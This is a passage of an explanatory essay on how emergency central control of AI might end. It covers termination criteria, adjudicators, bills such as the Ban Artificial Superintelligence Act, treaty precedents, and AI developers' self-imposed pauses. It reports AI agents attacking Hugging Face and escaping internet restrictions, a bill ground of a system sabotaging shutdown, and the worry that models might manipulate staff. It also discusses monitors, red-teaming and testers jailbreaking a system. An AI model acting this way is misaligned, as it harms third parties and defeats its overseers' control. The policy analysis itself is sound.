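# Deciding when an AI emergency is over: termination criteria and who rules on them

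## Central control of AI in an emergency, and the ways it could end

Under centralised control of AI, one authority has the sole right to develop the most capable AI systems or to decide who may. Researchers and legislators have proposed versions of this as an emergency measure. A controlling body (a government, an international project, conceivably a company) would take charge of advanced AI, or hold it back, until some danger had passed. It would then hand its authority back to ordinary law, to many developers or to many states, a step called devolution. It is hard to know when the danger has passed and to agree on who decides that it has.

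These proposals respond to worries about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that companies are on course to build systems far more capable than people while barely understanding how those systems work, and with no robust means of steering them. They regard human extinction as the likely result. Even if extinction is much less likely than they think, ordinary regulation still faces a problem. People usually make a technology safe by using it, watching it fail and fixing it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that this may not work here, since losing control of a system more powerful than its makers would be irreversible. She also supports state involvement on security grounds, citing the research organisation RAND's finding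 that without government help it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns in training.

Competition between developers is the other argument for central control. In July 2026 a swarm of agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers should slow down and said they would need the government's help to coordinate internationally, according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Neither man asked for a single authority, but one would solve the problem they describe, that a developer who slows down alone loses ground to one who does not. President Trump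 cites competition as a reason against limits on American AI, which he says would let China overtake the United States.

Central control is meant to be temporary because concentrated control over AI is itself one of the dangers. Barnett and Scher count a stable, global authoritarian regime among the catastrophes they want to prevent. They rate the risk of locking in a bad outcome as high if the US government races ahead with its own project, and as middling even under the international moratorium they favour.

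Calling the control "temporary" does little by itself to reduce that risk. A government that promises to give up control "when it is safe" can sincerely extend it every year for thirty years without anyone being able to show that it broke its promise. It will also employ many of the people best placed to judge whether the danger has passed, and it will hold the models they would need to examine. Meanwhile, companies that lose money under the control and officials who fear a foreign rival have reasons to announce that the danger is over when it is not. A rule that legislators write beforehand, when nobody yet knows whom it will favour, offers some protection against ending control too late or too early.

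### The forms that control could take

The most complete form of central control is a government-led project, in which a state directs frontier development itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, thinks a president might set one up without nationalising any company. Under the Defense Production Act the executive can compel firms to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. A government project might then control so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

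Her design has a board with binding authority, and checkpoints at which staff must present a safety case before continuing. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. She also wants the project's leaders to plan its end-state from the first day. But the checkpoints only determine whether the project may continue, so it could pass every one without the government ever having to give up its monopoly.

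The United States has no such project. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked companies to show the government new models up to 30 days before release and barred officials from making this mandatory, according to Straight Arrow News' *New executive order asks AI companies to share models with Trump admin*.

Barnett and Scher describe an international limit on AI development, a worldwide Halt on building and deploying frontier systems "until the field achieves justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk". They think reaching that confidence could take decades of research. States would first need an Off Switch, Barnett and Scher's term for the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work. States have not agreed on either.

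Emergency powers against particular companies or data centres are the only form of emergency control with a real precedent. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department relied on ordinary export law and sent an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular firm now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the legal basis as novel and uncertain, because a user who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model. A lawsuit followed on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days. The order showed that one department could make a frontier model unavailable worldwide by sending a letter, but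 it did not amount to centralised control, since Anthropic's rivals carried on developing their own models.

Some legislators want broader powers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a powerful system. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the possible grounds, which include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. In late November the bill was still in committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, whereas the Hugging Face breach, which its sponsors cite, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.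 The bill may therefore not cover a recent event that its drafters knew about. Conditions for ending an emergency may be even harder to write, because there is no past example to work from.

Senator Bernie Sanders has backed two further bills, neither of which is law. One would stop the building of AI data centres until "strong national safeguards are in place", according to his announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, includes a temporary pause on advanced AI.

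No government appears to have declared an AI emergency. Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor on 2 December 2026, but *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) explains that the speech changed no law, because under the National Emergencies Act only the president can formally declare one. The speech may still matter politically, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and Sanders plans to bring the superintelligence bill back in January. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that his address followed an announcement by Amodei that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, though such a halt binds only the company that adopts it. Trump, who could declare an emergency, has shown no wish to, and has said that he will not "hinder or stifle" the industry, according to CBS News'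 *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*. He has used the power elsewhere, declaring a national emergency in August over the security of the electricity grid, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency* (2026) records.

### Four questions about the ending

People who argue over how such control should end are often answering different questions. There are at least four.

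1. What condition ends the control? A termination criterion is a condition, stated in advance, whose fulfilment ends the emergency control altogether.
2. What evidence counts? This includes the burden of proof (who has the duty to produce the evidence, and loses if it falls short) and the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts the claim).
3. Who rules? The adjudicator is the person or body whose ruling decides whether a criterion has been met.
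4. What happens if nobody rules? The default rule settles whether the control then lapses or continues.

A law can establish who may end an emergency without setting criteria for when it should end. The US National Emergencies Act is an example. Under the text on govinfo, an emergency ends when Congress enacts a joint resolution ending it or the president proclaims its end. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1622* sets out the default, which is that an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice, within the preceding 90 days, that it will continue. These provisions contain no test of whether the danger has passed, so a president can comply with them while renewing an emergency after its cause has vanished or ending one while its cause remains.

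Unlike the American statute, Barnett and Scher's Halt includes a condition about risk, "justified confidence". But the phrase does not specify whose confidence is meant or how much justification is enough, and both matter a great deal.

The June 2026 order raised all four questions at once. Anthropic complained, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Outsiders who don't know the reason for a control cannot tell when that reason no longer applies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) urged Commerce to publish the steps that would alleviate the threat. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic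 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and that neither side detailed what had changed in the models. Engineers may have fixed a real flaw, or the government may have changed its mind and decided that the flaw was minor all along, as Anthropic maintained, and the public record is consistent with either explanation.

Default rules can determine whether emergency control continues when nobody makes a decision. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that the Kill Switch bill would give a company 48 hours to appeal against an emergency order, which would stay in force during the challenge. A slow appeal would therefore favour the government. Under the anniversary rule for national emergencies, by contrast, control ends if the government says nothing.

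### Two ways of being wrong

An adjudicator can err by declaring the emergency over while the danger persists (a false ending) or by keeping the emergency in force after the danger has passed (a false continuation). With a given quality of evidence, guarding against one error makes the other more likely.

In a hypothetical case, a government has sole control of frontier models and must give it up once the models pass a monthly safety test several times in a row. Dangerous models pass the test 70 per cent of the time and safe ones 95 per cent. If the law requires three consecutive passes, dangerous models have a 34 per cent chance of passing all three (0.7³), and safe ones have a 14 per cent chance of failing at least once (1 − 0.95³). If legislators then raise the requirement to twelve to reduce the risk of ending control too early, the chance that dangerous models pass every test falls to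 about 1 per cent. But the chance that safe models fail at least once, which would prolong control unnecessarily, rises to 46 per cent, and even models that never fail take nine months longer to meet the requirement.

These figures assume that each month's result is independent of the last, which makes the longer rule look more reliable than it is. A model that can fool the test one month may fool it every month, in which case twelve passes are little better evidence than three. Improving both numbers requires a better test. If dangerous models passed only 30 per cent of the time, requiring three passes would cut the chance of a false ending below 3 per cent and leave the other figure at 14 per cent.

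The law should lean towards continuing central control as long as someone can still end it later, since ending it too early might be irreversible, while ending it too late would only be a delay. But if the controlling body uses the extra years to entrench itself, continuing control after the emergency has passed may become just as hard to undo. This is the lock-in that worries Barnett and Scher.

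### Loosening and ending

Loosening control in steps eases some of the pressure. A relaxation condition, when met, loosens the control by a step without ending it. The June order was relaxed on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations, and terminated four days later, when Commerce lifted the controls on both models, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI has described something similar for the whole industry, with limits on capability that rise gradually as safety techniques improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

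Relaxing controls in steps has an advantage over a single verdict, because each step is a small trial that officials can reverse if something goes wrong. But a government can loosen a control many times without giving it up. Partial easing also lets the government choose who benefits, which it could not do under a complete ban. Altman complained in June of "the government picking the customers". OpenAI was limiting access to a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, so official vetting continued after the order against Anthropic ended. A law that sets conditions for relaxing controls but none for ending them could leave a country partly controlled indefinitely.

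The remaining question is who decides that the emergency is over. The controlling body could rule on its own emergency, as Commerce did in June. A court could rule after hearing from both the controlling body and those who want the control to end. A panel of outside experts could weigh the scientific evidence and either declare the danger over or advise whoever makes that decision. Inspectors could certify each milestone, named in advance, as the controlling body or the developers reached it. Or the law could set an automatic trigger, either a date or a measured value, that changes the legal position without a new decision.

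## What AI proposals say about their own ending

Most proposals to halt advanced AI include a phrase about when the halt would end, but they seldom name anyone to decide that the time has come. The best known is the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, and not to lift the ban before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably.

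Pollsters could measure public buy-in once somebody had decided which countries counted and how large a majority was "strong". Scientific consensus is harder to establish, because scientists would have to agree about a kind of system that the prohibition stops anyone from building. The two conditions are also only a minimum, not a termination criterion, because a government could keep the prohibition after both were met and still be doing what the signatories asked. People drafting treaties and bills have to supply the detailed provisions that an open letter can leave out.

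Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Their Halt would end when "the field", presumably AI researchers in general, has "justified confidence". But the field has no procedure for reaching a verdict, and many of its members work for the companies that a Halt would idle. Barnett and Scher also word the test in two ways. In their summary, the field must be confident that progress can resume "without catastrophic risk", which, read literally, demands zero risk. In their introduction, the test is "justified confidence in a positive outcome", which requires more than safety, since the world could avoid catastrophe and still turn out badly. They acknowledge the gap, listing "not a complete strategy" among the Halt's drawbacks and leaving the question of what a successful end-state would look like to further research.

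A draft treaty that Scher and others at MIRI published in 2025 is more specific. It would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, quotes three of its conditions for ending the agreement: an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) These conditions at least separate three dangers: systems that escape control, people who misuse them, and developers who race each other. Someone would still have to rule on whether the consensus was established, the controls were strong and the project was proceeding with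 due caution.

Finke assumes that everyone outside the global project would remain under the original limits. Meeting the condition about that project would therefore replace a worldwide cap with a worldwide monopoly, and somebody would have to write new conditions for ending the monopoly.

### A pause that lasts until a department is ready

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most developed attempt to write a halt into American law. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in September 2026. It combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence.

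The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, as Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Licensing would then replace the pause, so developers would not return to the ordinary law that preceded it. Companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

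This condition concerns the government's readiness and doesn't mention whether the danger has passed. A reasonable argument for this is that a competent regulator can judge each system separately, so nobody has to give a single verdict on AI as a whole. Staffing and published rules are also much easier to check than scientific confidence.

But the president and Congress control hiring and budgets, so they would also control the condition. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause for years by leaving its posts empty, and one who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and issue weak rules to end it early. The second is plausible, since Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes President Trump promising to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". The sponsors' one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*,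 from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, names nobody who would certify that the department was ready. The department's secretary would also adjust the computing threshold every year. If the secretary may raise it freely, the government could release one group of systems after another while the pause formally continued.

Sanders's earlier bill to stop the building of data centres has a clearer end point. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the moratorium lasts until Congress passes an AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". Everyone would know whether Congress had done that, and the moratorium would continue if it hadn't. The new law is supposed to ensure "the safety and prosperity of the American people", but Congress would be the only judge of whether it did, and could end the moratorium with a law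 that didn't make anyone safer.

The permanent ban on superintelligence has no ending condition, so its definition is very important. In the summary of 3 September, superintelligence included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When the sponsors introduced the bill three weeks later, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only equalled human performance would therefore probably no longer fall under the permanent ban. The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. A strict reading of "deceive humans" might cover models already on sale.

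### What earlier treaties did

Finke's paper, presented at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, is mostly about this neglected part of the proposals. He points out that states leave an agreement either because it has achieved its purpose or because one party wants to leave even though it has not. A good agreement would make the first more likely and the second less likely.

He looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria under which the whole treaty becomes void. They deal almost entirely with the second kind of exit, through time limits and rights of withdrawal.

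The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a fifteen-year term, with the option of a five-year extension. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term. The parties renewed it once, a month before it ran out. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Any party could do so after a minimum period without giving a reason, and the treaty would then end for everyone within two years.

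Several of the weapons treaties let a state withdraw over "extraordinary events" that "have jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country. In practice, the withdrawing state judges this for itself. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea used one in 2003 to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Many other parties to that treaty still do not accept that North Korea has left.

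Arms treaties probably lack a clause ending them once the danger has passed because their drafters did not expect nerve agents or warheads to become safe. Most people who want to halt AI, by contrast, hope to resume it. The survey is small, and Finke chose the treaties for their resemblance to an AI agreement, so it cannot show that a criterion based on risk would fail. But it suggests that the drafters of an AI treaty will find no such criterion to copy from arms or environmental treaties.

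### Seven kinds of condition

Finke scores possible conditions against four tests. Accuracy is whether a condition reflects the true level of risk, even when companies are trying to satisfy it and others are trying to keep the agreement in place. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met, using evidence that all parties trust. Sovereignty is whether a state still has a plausible way to leave the agreement if it changes its mind about the risks. Precedent is whether earlier agreements have used such a condition successfully.

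He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order depends on his scenario, in which the NATO states and China agree to cap the computing power used in training and consider AI about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. States that feared AI less would care more about sovereignty.

| Condition for loosening or ending the agreement | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
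|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to follow later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

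These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. In his text, Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium. A fixed time limit is the easiest to apply, and Amodei's idea of a waiting period is attractive for the same reason. But developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the years until then preparing to expand, and lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure.

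The medium score for accuracy seems generous for incidents. One database that Finke cites lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. Zero incidents is therefore unattainable, and drafters would have to choose a tolerable number. Anyone who wanted to prolong the agreement could also stage an incident. Finke's main objection, which is more serious, is that a quiet period under the restrictions is weak evidence that AI development would be safe without them.

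### Why the most accurate condition is hard to check

Finke gives only one criterion, progress in preparedness, a high score for accuracy. Preparedness means everything that reduces the risk, including research on controlling AI systems and understanding their inner workings, and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. The criterion is accurate because it concerns the danger itself, whereas a date or an incident count is only a stand-in. That also makes it hard to verify, because nobody has an agreed way to measure the danger. Finke gives it a medium score for verifiability but calls the question of how to determine progress "an open problem".

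One option Finke describes is to ask a council of experts for an overall forecast, such as the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years. The parties would compare the likelihood if the agreement stays in place with the likelihood if it ends. Finke's sentence has the comparison backwards, so as printed the agreement would end if it was substantially reducing the risk. He presumably means that it should end once it no longer does.

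Even the corrected version has a flaw. An agreement might stop reducing the risk because AI had become safe, or because a country outside it was building dangerous systems anyway. In both cases the council could truthfully report that the agreement made little difference, but the emergency would be over only in the first. The states might also reject the council's forecast because they worried more about unemployment than its members did, or less about rogue AI.

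The parties could make the question narrower and easier to answer by requiring mathematical proof that a system meets stated safety requirements, as the researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed. Checking a finished proof is fairly mechanical. But many developers think such proofs are infeasible for useful AI systems, and a proof covers only the requirements that somebody thought to write down.

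Testing is more practical, but it can mislead, and Finke gives an example. Zou and colleagues paid testers to try to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. After 3,000 combined hours, many testers had succeeded in some cases, but none had succeeded in all ten. The team then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found strategies that worked in all ten. If a treaty had required only that no tester succeed in every case, the system would have passed after the first trial.

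A third possibility is to require that researchers be able to explain a model's outputs through a complete list of the concepts it uses internally. Many researchers who study how AI models work internally are pursuing something like this, but they have not agreed on what would make the list complete.

A version of each of these that inspectors could check would cover only part of the danger, and Finke does not regard any of them as sufficient alone. A treaty could require several together. That would make it less likely that the emergency is declared over too soon, but more likely that it continues after the danger has passed, because a single requirement that is hard to meet could prolong it even when the others are met.

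### Putting off the question for five years

Finke recommends imposing the limits first and writing the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years. During that time the parties would set up a new organisation to propose the conditions and later determine whether they had been met. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree on them within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

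Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985. Its parties did not yet know enough about the ozone layer to commit to particular measures, so they agreed to research them and set no binding limits on emissions. Finke thinks AI moves too fast to wait like this, so he would impose the restrictions from the start. Living under them might also show the parties which conditions make sense.

Finke's plan names an adjudicator, unlike most of the others. The same organisation would write the test and decide whether it has been met, though the parties would have to approve the test first. Finke wants their approval because some governments will be more worried than others, and he expects negotiation to rule out conditions that are too lax or too strict.

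The default rule may undermine this. Under the plan, control lapses after five years, or seven with an extension, unless the parties agree on conditions. A government that wanted to resume unrestricted development would only have to reject each proposal and refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the agreement of some subset of the parties might be enough. That would prevent any single state from vetoing the conditions, but the excluded states would have less reason to sign. His plan also falls back on a time limit, which he scores low on accuracy, the quality he cares about most. In his scenario, the cap would weaken even if no one decided to loosen it, because better data and algorithms would let developers achieve more with the same computing power.

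Any state could also withdraw over extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to match the leading signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to respond as the rival's data centre opened. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would omit the withdrawal clause.

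He also mentions that states could avoid the problem by banning particular capabilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, instead of capping computing power. OpenAI's capability thresholds work in a similar way. A ban that described the danger exactly would need no condition for relaxing it, but nobody yet has a reliable way to measure such capabilities when developers have reasons to hide them.

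### The case for never lifting the ban

Some people think it is a mistake to look for an exit condition. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2023 that humanity should never develop AI beyond certain levels of capability. The campaign group ControlAI also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Sanders and Casar have written a bill that includes a permanent ban.

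The case for a ban with no scheduled review is strongest if lifting the ban by mistake would be irreversible. Every annual review would have to be right, because one mistake is enough for catastrophe. If each review has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly declaring superintelligence safe, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake over thirty reviews is 45 per cent (1 − 0.98³⁰).

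An exit condition also gives companies a target, and Finke expects firms with money at stake to work hard to meet it, whatever its purpose. They could pass the test without making their AI safe. If nobody can yet write a condition that prevents this, leaving one out may be safer than including a bad one.

Supporters can add that a permanent ban on superintelligence need not ban useful AI. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of possible medical breakthroughs. On this view, people could have most of what they want from AI while giving up only the systems that might overpower them.

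However, the sponsors' reasons fit a conditional ban better than a permanent one. Sanders said in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that he wanted to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". If researchers learned to control a superintelligent system, that reason would no longer apply, but the system would still be illegal because the bill defines superintelligence partly by its performance. Some supporters are more cautious about permanence. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

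### What permanence would cost

Critics usually object by pointing to AI's benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said that more capable AI could speed up medicine and science, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). When Representative Yassamin Ansari again called for a ban on artificial superintelligence after the November elections, a user who claimed to have terminal lung cancer asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*).

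How much this matters depends on how many of the benefits require superintelligence, which nobody knows. If weaker systems can find the cures, a permanent ban would cause little loss. Otherwise, the losses would continue for as long as the ban did, even if researchers solved the safety problem. A temporary halt would cause smaller losses, provided it ended.

A permanent ban in national law can also be reversed. Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that this would require Congress to act again, but Congress can repeal its own laws whenever it has the votes. If the ban had no termination criterion, a later majority could still end it, and would not have to show that anything had become safer. The difficulty of passing a repeal is probably a safeguard while the public is frightened, but less of one once a rival country appears to be ahead.

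A treaty could bind future governments more tightly. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The parties can still end the treaty at any time if they all agree, so in practice each party can veto its ending. A state may also invoke an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances to leave, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke finds it hard to predict when a state could rely on this rule, but he thinks it would likely apply if a country outside the treaty gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories.

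Finke expects governments to prefer an agreement with a plausible way out, because their estimates of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Governments that signed a treaty without an exit would be more likely to cheat if they changed their minds, and in his scenario the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. This objection is strongest while a capable country remains outside the treaty, because its progress gives the others a reason to leave. A treaty without an exit would be much easier to defend if every country able to build superintelligence had joined and each could see that the rest were complying.

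## The case for letting the controlling body decide

If a law sets a condition for ending emergency control but names nobody to apply it, the controlling body will end up applying it, because it is the one that has to give up control. There is a serious case for deliberately leaving the decision to that body.

Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams who work directly with a model to be the first to learn of a new danger. They would probably also be the first to know when the danger had passed, and an outside judge would have to get the test results and near-miss records from them. A defender can therefore argue that the controlling body will influence the decision whoever formally makes it, and that it is more honest to make that body answerable for the decision.

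The controlling body can also act faster than anyone else. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes rules the company adopted after its agents attacked Hugging Face. An automated monitor alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No court or panel works that quickly. But speed is a much better argument for letting the body start a halt than for letting it end one, because an hour's delay in stopping a dangerous system could be disastrous, while restarting a safe one a week late usually just costs money.

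A third argument is secrecy, because a full public account of why a system is now safe would describe old weaknesses that attackers could try on other systems. This is a good reason to hold the hearing in private, but it doesn't require excluding outsiders, who can read secret material without publishing it.

Finally, the controlling body answers for the outcome, whereas outside experts could declare the emergency over without answering for the result. This argument is hard to reconcile with the one about secrecy, because voters cannot hold officials to account for a decision if they never see the reasons for it. A mistake may also harm other people. OpenAI, for example, has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to hold the controlling body to account.

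### A procedure for stopping and restarting

Hastings-Woodhouse's design for a government AI project shows how a controlling body might make its judgement more trustworthy. Any member of the technical staff who suspected an extreme and imminent risk could stop a training run by instructing a designated colleague to halt it. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. One of her precedents is Toyota, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cable.

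Keeping the run stopped would require approval from more senior people. In her example, the staff would send a written justification to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams within the hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch a few hours later. The board, a civilian-led group of technical experts, would then decide whether to resume the run or extend the pause. A saboteur who abused the right to stop work could therefore halt it only briefly.

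Before training could resume, the technical teams would have to present the board with a safety case, including a plan for emergencies. They would have to do the same at routine checkpoints, which the project could pass only if a supermajority of the board agreed. If that meant two-thirds of a nine-member board, four members could stop the project from proceeding. The project would also have to wait if the science was too immature for the teams to make a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is too immature for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

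She is right to make stopping easy and restarting hard. But the board would be under pressure to approve a restart. She warns that an organisation's incentives favour the people with the least cautious assessments, and that a project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear that a rival would overtake it.

A safety case is also the wrong kind of evidence for ending central control. It can show that one system is acceptably safe when the people who built it run it under their own security and monitoring. Without central control, many developers would run such systems, and some would be less careful.

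### Pauses that OpenAI ended itself

No government project of this kind exists, so the closest evidence comes from companies that stopped their own work and later decided to restart it. OpenAI did this several times in 2026.

In early July, OpenAI's agents disrupted part of the company's internal infrastructure. The security team made fixes and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, by its own account before it understood the wider implications for containing and aligning its agents. The attack on Hugging Face came later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. OpenAI was better placed than anyone to see the danger but still resumed too early. An outside reviewer might also have missed the signs, but the episode weakens the claim that the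 best-informed body will make the best decision.

After discovering the attack on 20 July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August, after it had ended, so outsiders had no chance to question the restart beforehand.

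OpenAI said it had used the two weeks to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring, but did not say how much was enough. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", again without saying how much it needed. It set a more concrete condition for work on Astra, an upcoming model. Each piece of work could resume once engineers had moved it to an environment that met a new security standard. OpenAI wrote that standard and judged whether each piece of work met it.

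The next pause followed an incident in September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached an outside service. Singh dates the incident to 2 September in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. But OpenAI's technical report of 25 September gives the date as 20 September, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The earlier date is probably a typing error.

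This time OpenAI halted the training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had done more red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI itself decided that it had met these conditions, and it resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident. It announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

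An engineer could check the first half of the condition. The second half concerns effort, so OpenAI could satisfy it by running the tests, whatever they found. OpenAI had kept a few network connections for purposes such as logging, and its red team found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has patched its software and tightened network restrictions. It also barred its frontier models from the live internet during training, which its stated condition had not required.

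The condition for relaxing that ban is also vague. OpenAI will keep the ban until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not describe those improvements.

By then, OpenAI was moving towards the kind of procedure Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. On 28 September, three days before the restart, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", so they were not yet a requirement that could have stopped the restart.

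The September incident suggests that the safeguards behind the previous restart were inadequate, as Kahn concludes. That restart was a small-scale example of declaring an emergency over too soon. It seems to have done little harm, because OpenAI contained the incident and could stop again. A government that had already given up its emergency powers might not be able to do the same.

### What outsiders could check

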